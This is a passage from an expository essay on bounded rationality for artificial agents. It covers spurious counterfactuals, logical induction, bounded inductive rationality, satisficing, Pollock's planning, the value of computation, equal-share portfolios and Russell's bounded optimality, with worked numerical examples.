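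Another repair, the "chicken rule", makes the agent take any action that it proves it won't take. If it proves that it won't take the ten, for example, it takes the ten. The agent can then no longer get from step 1 to step 2, because it can't rule out that the new rule will apply. According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent without such a rule could also be open to manipulation, because an adversary could control its action by giving it a spurious proof. But the rule is dangerous if the agent's assumptions contain a hidden contradiction. The agent could then prove anything, including that it won't press a button that destroys it, and the rule would make it press the button.

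Some people suggest that a real agent will never be certain of its own action, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting estimates can still be useless. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left-hand path, and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect the right-hand path to go badly, since a damaged robot does many things badly. That expectation gives it no information about where the path leads. If the robot always goes left because of it, the robot makes the same kind of mistake as the agent that takes the five.

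The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. This works in the simple case, provided the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. A less obvious problem than the risk of traps is that the agent learns only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. A single random theft might go unpunished, so stealing looks profitable in the experiments. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose program steals as a matter of policy.

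*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that the agent reason about an imaginary agent that takes the ten, instead of about itself taking it. The statement "the imaginary agent takes the ten" isn't false, so it doesn't imply every other statement. The idea had not been checked with a theorem prover, and the post leaves open whether it has a hidden flaw. The agent would also have to decide what else to change in the imaginary case, such as other people's predictions about it.

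Demski and Garrabrant use the example of choosing the larger of two sums because people find it easy, yet nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to do it. They don't expect future machines to be unable to make the choice. A person who knows she will take the ten may have absurd ideas about what would lead her to take the five, such as having gone blind, but she still sees that the five is worth less.

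### When others can predict the choice

Random experiments cause more trouble when someone rewards the agent for being predictable. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that gets a small reward for taking the ten and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the five. Suppose the predictor knows only as much as the agent does, and pays it $100 times the probability it assigned to the agent taking the five. Suppose also that 1% of the time the agent takes the note it usually leaves.

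| The agent usually takes | Bonus | Total if it takes the five | Total if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| The ten | $1 | $6 | $11 |

Whatever the agent usually does, it correctly finds from its experiments that the ten pays $5 more. It therefore learns to take the ten, which is the best choice in each round given the bonus, and gets $11 in most rounds. A policy of usually taking the five would have earned it $104 in most rounds.

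The same conflict can arise without any experiments. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice gets a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. He then states his probability p that it is high, and she loses p² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents. So once she has seen that her card is low, showing it has the higher expected value, even though she would lose less on average with a policy of never showing cards.

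Under a proposal called updateless decision theory, Alice should do whatever she would have committed to before seeing the card. This works well in the card game, but the theory requires her earlier self to have foreseen every situation that might arise, which a bounded agent can't do.

### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

An agent that can't prove what its program will do might still assign probabilities to the program's possible outputs. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires an agent to be at least as confident of a statement's logical consequences as of the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the digit without calculating it.

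In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 30% will buy or sell shares at 30 cents. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader that uses an efficient program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard.

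Suppose the reasoner kept giving a probability of 15% to claims that particular distant digits of pi are 7s. If a tenth of these claims are true, and no efficient program can predict which, a trader could sell shares in them at 15 cents, pay out 10 cents a share on average, and keep the 5-cent difference for as long as the reasoner did this. A logical inductor's probabilities for such claims must therefore settle at about 10%.

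A logical inductor also learns to predict its own beliefs, even when sentences about them seem paradoxical. Consider the sentence "at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this sentence a probability below 80%". If you are confident then that it is true, your high probability makes it false, and if you are confident that it is false, your low probability makes it true. A logical inductor that faces a series of such sentences learns to give them probabilities so close to 80% that no efficient trader can tell whether each will be above or below it.

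An agent with beliefs like these can estimate how likely it is to take the ten without contradicting itself. But to claim that the five is best, it also needs an accurate belief about what it would get by taking the ten, and the criterion doesn't guarantee one. Garrabrant imagines a single trader that starts with most of the money in the market. It makes one bet that the agent will get 5 if it takes the five, and another that the agent will get nothing if it takes the ten. The second bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent uses the resulting prices and takes the five, so the trader wins its first bet and gets its money back on the second. It can do the same in every later round.

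This shows that a logical inductor can make the mistake forever, though not that every one will. Replies to Garrabrant's post point out that an agent can avoid the mistake in this simple case by assigning probability 1 to everything it has already proved. The problem remains when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar gap in mathematics. In 1993, a mathematician could say sensible things about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. After the theorem was proved in 1994, strictly speaking, anything would follow. They have no guarantee that a logical inductor gives reasonable answers about what would follow if a disproved statement were true. Their program also isn't designed to make decisions or to choose what to think about, and no general method can work out how long its probabilities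 will take to become accurate.

### An offer that punishes the best choice

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by never asking what an untaken action would have led to. One of their reasons is the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an agent chooses between two options. Option A always yields 0.5. Option B yields 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this same problem, and 0 if it chooses B.

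Suppose the agent doesn't choose at random and knows everything that follows from its program. If it is going to choose A, it knows that B is worth 1, so it should choose B. If it is going to choose B, it knows that B is worth nothing, so it should choose A. It can't choose the option it knows to be best, because whichever it picks, the terms of the offer imply that the other was worth 0.5 more. A is still the sensible choice, since B pays nothing to any agent that takes it.

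Their theory concerns an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round, it chooses from a finite list of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options it didn't choose. The agent also has a set of hypotheses to consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" if it meets two conditions:

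- No overestimation: in the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises in those tests must grow without limit.

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8 but tests yield only 0.6 on average, the total shortfall will be about 20 after 100 tests, and the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis. If tests always yield the predicted 0.8, the agent must eventually raise its own estimate to at least 0.8. To meet the first condition, the agent must then receive that much on average.

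The agent needs the promises because average rewards can be misleading. Suppose each round offers a choice of several sums of money, and one hypothesis always recommends the largest. If the agent tests that hypothesis mainly in rounds where all the sums are small, its average reward may be lower than that of a worse hypothesis tested in rounds with larger sums. Comparing each reward with the promise for that round corrects for this.

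### Learning to take the sure payment

These conditions determine the agent's long-run behaviour if it faces the adversarial offer in every round. One hypothesis always recommends A and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is never too high, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.5, and its average reward must be at least 0.5 in the long run. Since B gives no reward, an agent that chose B in 10% of rounds would average only 0.45. The share of rounds in which the agent chooses B must therefore shrink to zero.

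Their other main example is a bet on pi, written in zeros and ones. In each round, the agent can take a sure payment, whose size varies, or a reward equal to a very distant digit of pi. Suppose half of these digits are ones and the agent has no way of predicting them, which seems likely but which nobody has proved. Two kinds of hypothesis are enough to guide it:

1. One always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. It always keeps its promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment.
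2. Others always recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5, such as 0.49 or 0.499. The digits pay 0.5 on average, so these also keep their promises in the long run, and the agent's estimate must approach at least 0.5.

The agent must therefore earn, on average, at least the larger of 0.5 and the sure payment. If the payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3, this comes to 0.55 per round. Always taking the payment would earn 0.45, and always taking the digit would earn 0.5. To reach 0.55, the agent must take the payment when it is 0.6 and the digit when the payment is 0.3, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Under standard decision theory, the agent would have to calculate each digit, however long that took.

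### What Oesterheld and colleagues prove

They show how to build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses in each round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but never more than the money it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose a hypothesis has 1 unit of money, bids 0.8 and earns a reward of 0.5. It is left with 0.7, so it can't bid 0.8 in the next round. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which keeps the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run.

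The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. No agent can meet the standard against every program that runs as fast as it does, because one of those programs could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the program.

Two further theorems extend the examples. If the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees a reward in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least as high as the average of those guarantees. If the agent can't predict an option's rewards but can calculate their average, its long-run average reward will be at least as high as that average.

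The results are less definite when two such agents play against each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. The agents may learn to cooperate almost all the time, or they may settle into cooperating in a quarter of the rounds and defecting in the rest, for an average of about 0.3. Both patterns meet the standard, so meeting it doesn't show that the agents have found the best arrangement available.

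An alternative is to require that average regret shrinks to zero. In the adversarial offer, an agent can achieve this only if it can choose at random in a way that the offer can't depend on. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that low regret can be a poor aim. In one of their cases, an agent chooses option 1 with probability p. Option 1 gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and option 2 gives p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have given 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but gets only 0.25.

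### From the long run to a single decision

Under the theory, only the reward in the current round matters, so an action that yields a reward of 0.9 now and ruins every later round counts as better than one that yields 0.8 and does no harm. As with asymptotic optimality, an agent whose tests have ruined its chances of future reward can still meet the standard if it learns to expect no reward.

The guarantees also apply only to the limit of an endless series. An agent could choose B in the first million adversarial offers and still meet the standard, because a finite number of bad choices doesn't affect the long-run average. Someone who knows only that an agent meets the standard therefore has no grounds to believe that its current choice is good, let alone the best.

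Oesterheld and colleagues write that there cannot be a general theory of how best to use a fixed amount of computation, such as ten hours on a particular computer, on any given problem. They say one might also want such a theory to give practical odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They don't prove that the theory is impossible. Their claim is about a theory that would work for any problem, so it doesn't rule out justifying a particular decision. For example, a courier who has a certificate of optimality for a route can still prove that no route is shorter.

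There is good reason to doubt that such a theory could exist. For any single digit of pi, there is a tiny program that prints the right answer, and no other program can do better. But nobody can tell which program this is without already knowing the digit. Over an endless series of digits, a program can't succeed by storing a few answers, so it makes more sense to ask which method works best.

Anyone drawing a conclusion about one decision would have to rely on the agent's track record. If its rewards have closely matched its estimates over 10,000 bets on pi, those bets, not the theorem, are the evidence for its next estimate, because the theorem is compatible with any results in those 10,000 bets.

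## Is "good enough" a more defensible standard than "best"?

An agent that can't show that its action is the best available may still be able to show that it is good enough. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on this idea in the 1950s. An agent that "satisfices", in Simon's term, sets a threshold for what is good enough and takes the first option it finds that meets it.

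### Simon's case for a threshold

When Simon (1955) wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, economists usually described an "economic man" who knows his options, has stable preferences, and can calculate which option gives him the most of what he wants. Simon argued that real people have neither the information nor the computing power for this. One simplification he proposed was to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. A chess player who finds a sequence of moves that forces a win can then play it without checking whether other moves would also win. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth.

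Simon considered the objection that someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory but would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. He replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or reject the $16,000 before knowing whether anyone will offer more.

A paper he published the next year describes an imaginary animal that wanders over a surface with scattered heaps of food. It can see a few moves ahead and store energy for a limited number of moves. Suppose each move brings 1,000 new points into view, one point in 10,000 has food, and the animal can make 100 moves between meals. Even if it wanders at random and eats the first food it sees, it has about a 99.995% chance of seeing some in time. Finding the shortest route between heaps would hardly improve its chance of survival. But if only one point in a million has food, the same behaviour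 gives it less than a 10% chance, so whether a simple rule is good enough depends on the environment.

As with the courier's routes, it is also easier to check that an option is good enough than that it is best. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point. But passing a threshold doesn't show how much better the alternatives are. If a health department sets out to save 5,000 people and finds a plan that saves 5,200, it has met its target, even if a plan it never examined would have saved 9,900.

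In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon said that people can satisfice either by finding the best solution to a simplified problem or by finding a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. He thought neither approach was better in general. Jill takes the first approach if she maximises expected value over four coarse outcomes, and the second if she looks for a drug that seems acceptable given everything in John's file.

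### Pollock's case against optimal plans

Simon's argument suggests that an agent with enough information and computing power should still aim for the best. The philosopher John Pollock disagreed, arguing in *Against Optimality* that outside simplified problems, sophisticated agents such as a rover exploring an unfamiliar planet usually have no best plan to find.

He begins with the standard advice to choose the action with the highest expected value. Suppose a robot has to deliver a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. Each delivery is worth 100 points, each trip costs 10, and carrying both metals at once causes damage with an expected cost of 30. (The figures are illustrative.)

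| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| One trip with the gold | 90 |
| One trip with the silver | 90 |
| One trip with both | 160 |
| Two trips, one for each metal | 180 |

If the robot compares single trips, it will carry both metals at once. Making two trips would be better, but neither trip alone scores well enough to be chosen. The robot therefore has to compare plans, which are groups of actions.

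Unlike single actions, plans can always be extended. Suppose an office robot can deliver a document to office 1, worth 10 points, or to office 2, worth 8, and only one office needs a copy. Going to office 1 scores more than going to office 2, but less than going to office 2 and then recharging the battery, which adds 5 points for a total of 13. Going to office 1 and then recharging scores 15, and a plan that goes to office 2, recharges and runs another errand may score still more. A rule that permitted only plans with no better competitor would therefore permit none of these.

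One could try to forbid comparisons with plans that add unrelated errands. Pollock answers that this would rule out the best plan for the truck, which also combines two unrelated deliveries. The only plans that can't be extended are those that cover everything the agent will ever do, which he calls "universal plans". If an agent distinguishes situations by just 300 yes-or-no properties, its universal plan would need instructions for about 10⁹⁰ situations.

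Pollock's argument works best against claims that leave the scope of the plan open. The claim that going to office 1 is the best way for a mail-delivery robot to deliver a particular document has a clear scope, and the robot can justify it as long as the delivery doesn't interfere with its other errands. Pollock accepts that optimality makes sense for restricted tasks like this, and suggests that such a robot might work that way.

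One of Pollock's own examples also shows that an agent can sometimes prove that a plan is best without constructing a universal plan. A table holds 300 blocks, each with its own button, and the agent gets 300 presses. Each press costs $2, and the agent earns $100 for each block removed. Pressing a button always removes a clean block but has only a 10% chance of removing a greasy one, and each block has a 50% chance of being greasy. Between presses, the agent may pay $1 to see which blocks are left. Pollock reports that people quickly find the best plan, which is to press every button once and never look. None of the planning programs he surveyed could find it, and the agent could reach more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge.

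But the proof is short. Pressing an untried button is worth (0.55 × 100) − 2 = $53 on average. Pressing one that has already failed is worth only (0.1 × 100) − 2 = $8, since the block must be greasy. No press is worth more than $53, so no plan is worth more than 300 × $53 = $15,900, and pressing every button once is worth exactly that. As with the courier's round trip, the plan and the bound together form a certificate of optimality. The proof is this simple because the blocks don't affect one another, whereas a rover's errands share the same battery and daylight.

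### Locally global planning

Pollock proposes a method called "locally global planning", which never searches for a best plan. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The method works as follows:

1. Begin with an empty master plan.
2. Think of a change, which may add plans, delete them, or do both at once.
3. Estimate the expected value of the master plan with and without the change.
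4. Make the change if it raises the expected value, then go back to step 2.

The gain from a change C to a master plan M is its marginal expected value:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M after the change) − EV(M)

The agent never finishes this process. When it needs to act, it follows whatever master plan it has. The office robot might first think of going to office 2, which raises the value of its master plan from 0 to 8. Later it thinks of going to office 1 instead, which raises the value to 10, and then of recharging, which raises it to 15.

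Pollock's agent provisionally accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing and replaces it when it finds a better one. Pollock distinguishes this from satisficing. He thinks a satisficing agent would reject any plan below its threshold and settle for the first one above it.

Recalculating the whole master plan for every change would take a long time, so Pollock lets the agent assume that a new plan's value adds to the rest unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. A rover might plan to drill into a rock and to climb a hill, then discover that doing both would drain its battery, and add a stop to recharge. This works only if the rover's rough plans are usually worth having, their values usually add together, and it can find the exceptions and repair most of them without too much computation. Pollock admits that nobody yet knows whether an agent can search for such conflicts efficiently.

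The truck example shows how the method can get stuck. Suppose the robot first adopts the single trip with both metals, worth 160. Adding a trip for the gold would deliver nothing new and lower the plan's value by 10, and replacing the combined trip with one for the gold alone would lower the value to 90. To improve its plan, the robot has to delete the combined trip and add both separate trips in one change. Pollock's rule allows this, but the robot has to think of it. If it has 30 plans and an improvement requires deleting five of them, there are 142,506 sets of five to consider, even before it decides what to add.

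The method also has no rule for how long to think before acting. A plan worth 1 point is better than doing nothing, so the robot may carry it out, even if another minute's thought would have produced a plan worth 100.

Pollock developed the theory further in *Thinking about Acting* (2006). In his review of the book, the philosopher Adam Morton remarks that on this account someone buying a paperback at an airport should compare the options as parts of an outline plan for a large chunk of her life. Pollock argues that each part of the procedure is manageable, but Morton replies that a combination of efficient procedures may not be efficient as a whole. He also points out that people make mistakes when they follow intricate routines, though this is less serious for a robot, which can follow a long routine exactly. His main complaint, that Pollock doesn't show that his compromise between careful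 calculation and rough planning is better than others, applies to robots too.

A robot that follows the method can therefore claim that its master plan is the best it has considered, if its estimates haven't changed. To claim that its search was good enough, it would also need some account of when to stop searching.

### Is satisficing just maximising with search costs?

Some economists think such an account turns satisficing back into maximising. If looking for options takes time or money, an agent that wants the best overall result should stop when the expected gain from another look is no longer worth the time or money. The threshold is then only a rule for when to stop.

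Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each look reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02, and there is no deadline. An agent holding an offer worth t will see a better one on the next look with probability 1 − t, and a better offer improves on t by (1 − t)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − t)²/2. This equals 0.02 when t is 0.8, so the agent should keep looking until it finds an offer of at least 0.8.

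| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

The agent can prove that no other stopping rule has a higher expected result, where the result is the offer minus the cost of finding it. But when it accepts an offer of 0.85, it isn't claiming that this is the best offer available, because it knows that each further look would have a 15% chance of finding a better one.

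The threshold is justified only if the agent knows the cost and the spread of offers. If each look actually costs 0.08, the best threshold is 0.6, and an agent that insists on 0.8 averages 0.5 instead of 0.6. If offers range from 0 to 2, the best threshold is about 1.72, and an agent that stops at 0.8 averages about 1.37 instead of 1.72. If offers range only from 0 to 0.75, the agent never sees an offer of 0.8 and keeps paying for new looks forever.

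In an appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon works out the best acceptance price for someone selling a house, and observes that the seller would need to know the probabilities of all later offers. A seller without this information can start with a high price, see what people offer, and adjust. Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer found similar behaviour among 628 used-car dealers. Most began in the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. This rule avoids waiting forever for an impossible offer, but there is no proof that 3% and 24 days are the best figures.

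An agent that learns about the offers as it goes may not be able to use a threshold, as the economist Michael Rothschild pointed out in 1974. Suppose a seller knows that he is in one of two markets. In the poor market, every offer is 0.3. In the good market, half are 0.5 and half are 0.9. If he sees 0.3, he should accept it, because he now knows he will never see a better offer. If he sees 0.5, he should pay 0.02 to look again, because he has an even chance of gaining 0.4. He should therefore accept 0.3 but reject 0.5, which no single threshold would allow.

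The reply also risks becoming empty. An agent that always takes the first offer, however bad, is maximising if another look costs 0.5 or more, just as the program that always prescribes the cheapest drug maximises savings. To show that the agent is maximising, someone has to separately measure the cost of looking instead of inferring it from when the agent stopped.

### Deciding how long to think

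An agent that doesn't know the range of offers could study the market before it sets a threshold. It would then have to decide how long to study, and making that decision also takes effort. John Conlisk described this regress in a 1996 survey. If solving a problem P takes effort, the agent faces a larger problem, F(P), of how best to solve P given that effort. But solving F(P) also takes effort, which leads to F(F(P)), and so on. The extra levels can easily take more effort than they save. For example, someone who spends four minutes working out whether a three-minute calculation is worthwhile has spent longer than the calculation would have taken.

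Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that a mathematical model can include every level of deciding how to decide and still have a consistent solution. The idea of an ideal way to deliberate is therefore not contradictory, but his result doesn't give a bounded agent a way to find it with limited time and computing power.

Sometimes an agent clearly shouldn't calculate which action is best. An exercise in *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives an agent three options: turn left, turn right, or work out which turn has the higher expected utility and then take it. If left has the higher expected utility, calculating also leads the agent to turn left, but only after it has spent time and effort, so it would have done better to turn left immediately. This assumes that the agent's probabilities already reflect everything the calculation would show. A real agent may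 be unsure what the calculation would show, and then calculating can be worthwhile.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this precise in work published in 1991. They treated a computation as an action and defined its value roughly as follows:

value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the action that now looks best − cost of the time taken

Suppose a robot estimates that the left-hand path is worth 10 and the right-hand path 8. It can run a calculation that reduces its payoff by 0.4 and shows whether the right-hand path is worth 4 or 12, which are equally likely. The robot will then take the left-hand path for 10 or the right-hand path for 12, which averages 11, so the calculation has a net value of 11 − 10 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the calculation could only show that the right-hand path is worth 7 or 9, the robot would go left either way and lose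 0.4.

To use the formula, the robot has to predict how a calculation might change its estimates, which also takes time. Russell and Wefald reduced that time by using statistics about similar computations and by considering one computation at a time. Considering them one at a time can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the right-hand path's value of 8 depends on two unknown factors, each equally likely to add or subtract 1.5, and checking each factor takes time worth 0.05. One check can raise the estimate only to 9.5, which is still below 10, so the robot doesn't make it. But there is a 25% chance that both factors are favourable and the path is worth 11. Checking both would therefore gain 0.25 on average and take time worth at most 0.10.

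The formula therefore ends the regress only because the robot follows the rule for valuing computations without checking whether that rule is worth using. A developer can justify building in the rule by testing it in advance on similar decisions, when there is more time.

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* discusses the same difficulty for agents that have already settled on a plan. In one example, someone has bought train tickets to see a musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. Checking whether to reopen the decision has to take less computation than making it again, since otherwise the agent could decide afresh every time. The check will also make mistakes, because a perfect one would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that the agent reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in a respect it can assess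 with almost no computation, such as who is performing. The agent may then miss an option whose advantages take longer to recognise.

### A price on departing from habit

The theory that Ortega and colleagues describe puts a price on departing from a default policy. Let Q(x) be the probability that the agent would choose option x by default, before looking into it, and let P(x) be the probability that it chooses x after deliberating. The agent picks the P that maximises:

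Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and is zero if it hasn't moved. A higher α reduces the penalty for departing from the default. The solution is to choose each option x with a probability proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

Suppose a doctor by default prescribes an old drug 90% of the time and a new one 10% of the time, and the new drug is worth 1 point and the old one 0. If α is 2, she will prescribe the new drug about 45% of the time, and if α is 5, about 94%.

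An agent can follow the solution without listing all its options. If the highest possible value is 1, it draws an option x at random from its default policy and accepts it with probability e^(α(U(x) − 1)). If it rejects the option, it draws another. This is satisficing with a random threshold. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million options, most of them mediocre. With their spread of values, an agent with an α of 10 needs about 19 draws on average and gets an option worth about 0.89. With an α of 100, it needs about 199 draws and gets an option worth about 0.99. The figures would be practically the same for a billion options with the same spread.

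The method avoids an exhaustive search, but someone still has to justify both the default and the penalty for departing from it. The doctor who prescribes the worse drug most of the time is "optimal" when α is 2, and showing that this is reasonable would require evidence that changing her habits is that hard. If her default gives the new drug zero probability, she will never prescribe it, whatever the penalty.

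### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Investment is a well-known test of whether a simple rule can do better than an attempt to optimise. An investor can divide her money equally among the available assets, or use past returns to calculate the proportions that offer the best balance of return and risk. For 25 assets, the calculation requires 25 average returns and 325 figures for how the returns vary, separately and together.

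In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal shares with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. Several of the models were designed to cope with errors in the estimates. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. None of the models consistently did better than equal shares. For one set of American industry sectors, equal shares had a monthly ratio of 0.19. The optimised portfolio had a ratio of 0.38 when they calculated it with hindsight, but only 0.08 when they used just the data available at the time.

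The optimiser favours assets whose past returns were high partly by luck, so it suffers from the optimiser's curse. Average returns also take a long time to estimate accurately. If an asset's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an average estimated from ten years of data has a standard error of about 0.46 points. Reducing that to 0.1 points would take 2,500 months, or more than 200 years. Investors usually use five or ten years of data, but DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated, using figures typical of the American stock market, that the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

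These results don't show that equal shares are the best portfolio, or even that they are always a good one. The portfolio that the rule produces depends on how the assets are listed. Adding a second, nearly identical technology fund to a list of one technology fund and one bond fund raises the share of technology from a half to two-thirds, although the available investments have barely changed.

Other researchers have also challenged the comparison. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that optimisation had done badly because the tests used expected returns estimated from short samples. In their own tests, which used longer records or simple, plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios usually did better than equal shares. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the tests had favoured equal shares because they made the optimiser hold extreme portfolios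 and trade heavily. They found that simpler methods, which adjust the shares according to estimated risk and return, could beat equal shares even after trading costs.

Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou reported in 2011 that a mixture of equal shares and an optimised portfolio did better than equal shares in most of their tests. This makes sense if past returns contain some useful information, but not enough to justify treating estimates based on them as exact.

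## Can a developer justify the claim for the program instead of for each action?

DeMiguel and his colleagues judged equal shares by how the rule performed over many years, without needing to show that any one month's portfolio was the best available. A developer can similarly argue that no other program the machine could run would do better overall, rather than that each action maximises the objective. Russell calls this standard for programs bounded optimality.

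### The best program for a particular machine

Much AI research had aimed at programs that would find the best action given enough time. In their 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian objected that such programs can behave absurdly in practice. Such a chess program would pick the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and so lose on time under tournament rules. Adding a layer that decides how long to think brings back Conlisk's regress, because that layer takes time too. Russell and Subramanian proposed comparing whole programs, since a designer chooses a program and the program then generates all the thinking and actions.

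The designer needs a machine M, a set of environments with their probabilities, and a score for every history that might unfold. The value of a program l is its average score:

V(l) = p(E₁) × V(l, M, E₁) + p(E₂) × V(l, M, E₂) + …

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the score when M runs l in E, including the effects of any delay. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher value.

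Their main example is a mail sorter, which scans the address on a letter and has to send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A program for the sorter is a sequence of reading procedures. When a signal announces the next letter, the machine acts on the most reliable reading it has finished. Suppose there are three readers, with running times and success rates that Russell and Subramanian use in an illustration:

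- Quick: takes 2 seconds and picks the right bin 20% of the time.
- Medium: takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time.
- Slow: takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time.

If the next letter always comes after 6 seconds, the best program runs the medium reader alone. If the gap between letters is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds, the slow reader finishes in time for only 30% of letters, so it sorts 0.3 × 70% = 21% of all letters correctly. The medium reader finishes in time for half and sorts 25% of all letters correctly. Running the quick reader and then the medium one also gives 25%, and no sequence does better.

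The designer of this sorter knows that it will often do the wrong thing. For 30% of letters there would have been time for the slow reader, but the program uses the medium reader's answer because those letters can't be identified in advance. Even when the medium reader finishes, it picks the wrong bin half the time, although the scanned image shows the address and so the best action on that evidence was to use the right bin. The program can therefore be the best one for the machine even when a particular action isn't the best one on the evidence.

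Russell and Subramanian also simulated a letter sorter with 40 neural networks, in which the slower networks were more accurate. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same machine. Its advantage grew as the gaps between letters became more variable, because a sequence produces a rough answer early and improves it if there is time.

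### Three things to justify

The best program depends on the environments the designer has in mind. The table shows the percentage of letters sorted correctly if every gap length up to a maximum is equally likely.

| Program | Gaps up to 4 seconds | Gaps up to 10 seconds | Gaps up to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reader | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| Medium reader | 0% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Slow reader | 0% | 21% | 45.5% |
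| Quick, then medium | 10% | 25% | 37.5% |

A designer who expects gaps of up to 10 seconds might reasonably install the medium reader, but it would sort nothing in an office where letters arrive at least every 4 seconds. The probabilities of the environments play the same role as AIXI's prior. A post office can at least estimate these probabilities by timing its letters for a month, but a developer whose program will answer anyone's questions about anything has no comparable list of environments to measure.

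The designer must also justify how they score the program's long-run results. The mail sorter's handling of one letter does not affect the next, so its long-run score is the sum of its scores for individual letters. But an antibiotic prescribed today may make an infection harder to treat ten years later, so the designer of a prescribing program has to score the whole history or use an early measure as a surrogate for the late effects.

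The developer also has to search for the program. Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one of the best sequences runs the readers in order of accuracy, but with 40 readers this still leaves about a trillion sequences. If running times are whole seconds, as in their simulation, their algorithm can find a best sequence in roughly a million steps. They report a proof by John Binder that the search can take exponentially long if the developer can only look up the distribution of gaps one point at a time.

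These results cover only sequences of readers that the designer already has, which are a tiny fraction of the programs a computer could run. The number of different programs that fit in 8 megabytes of memory has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian say they cannot yet identify which of them plays the best chess, and they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when the designer has more kinds of program to choose from.

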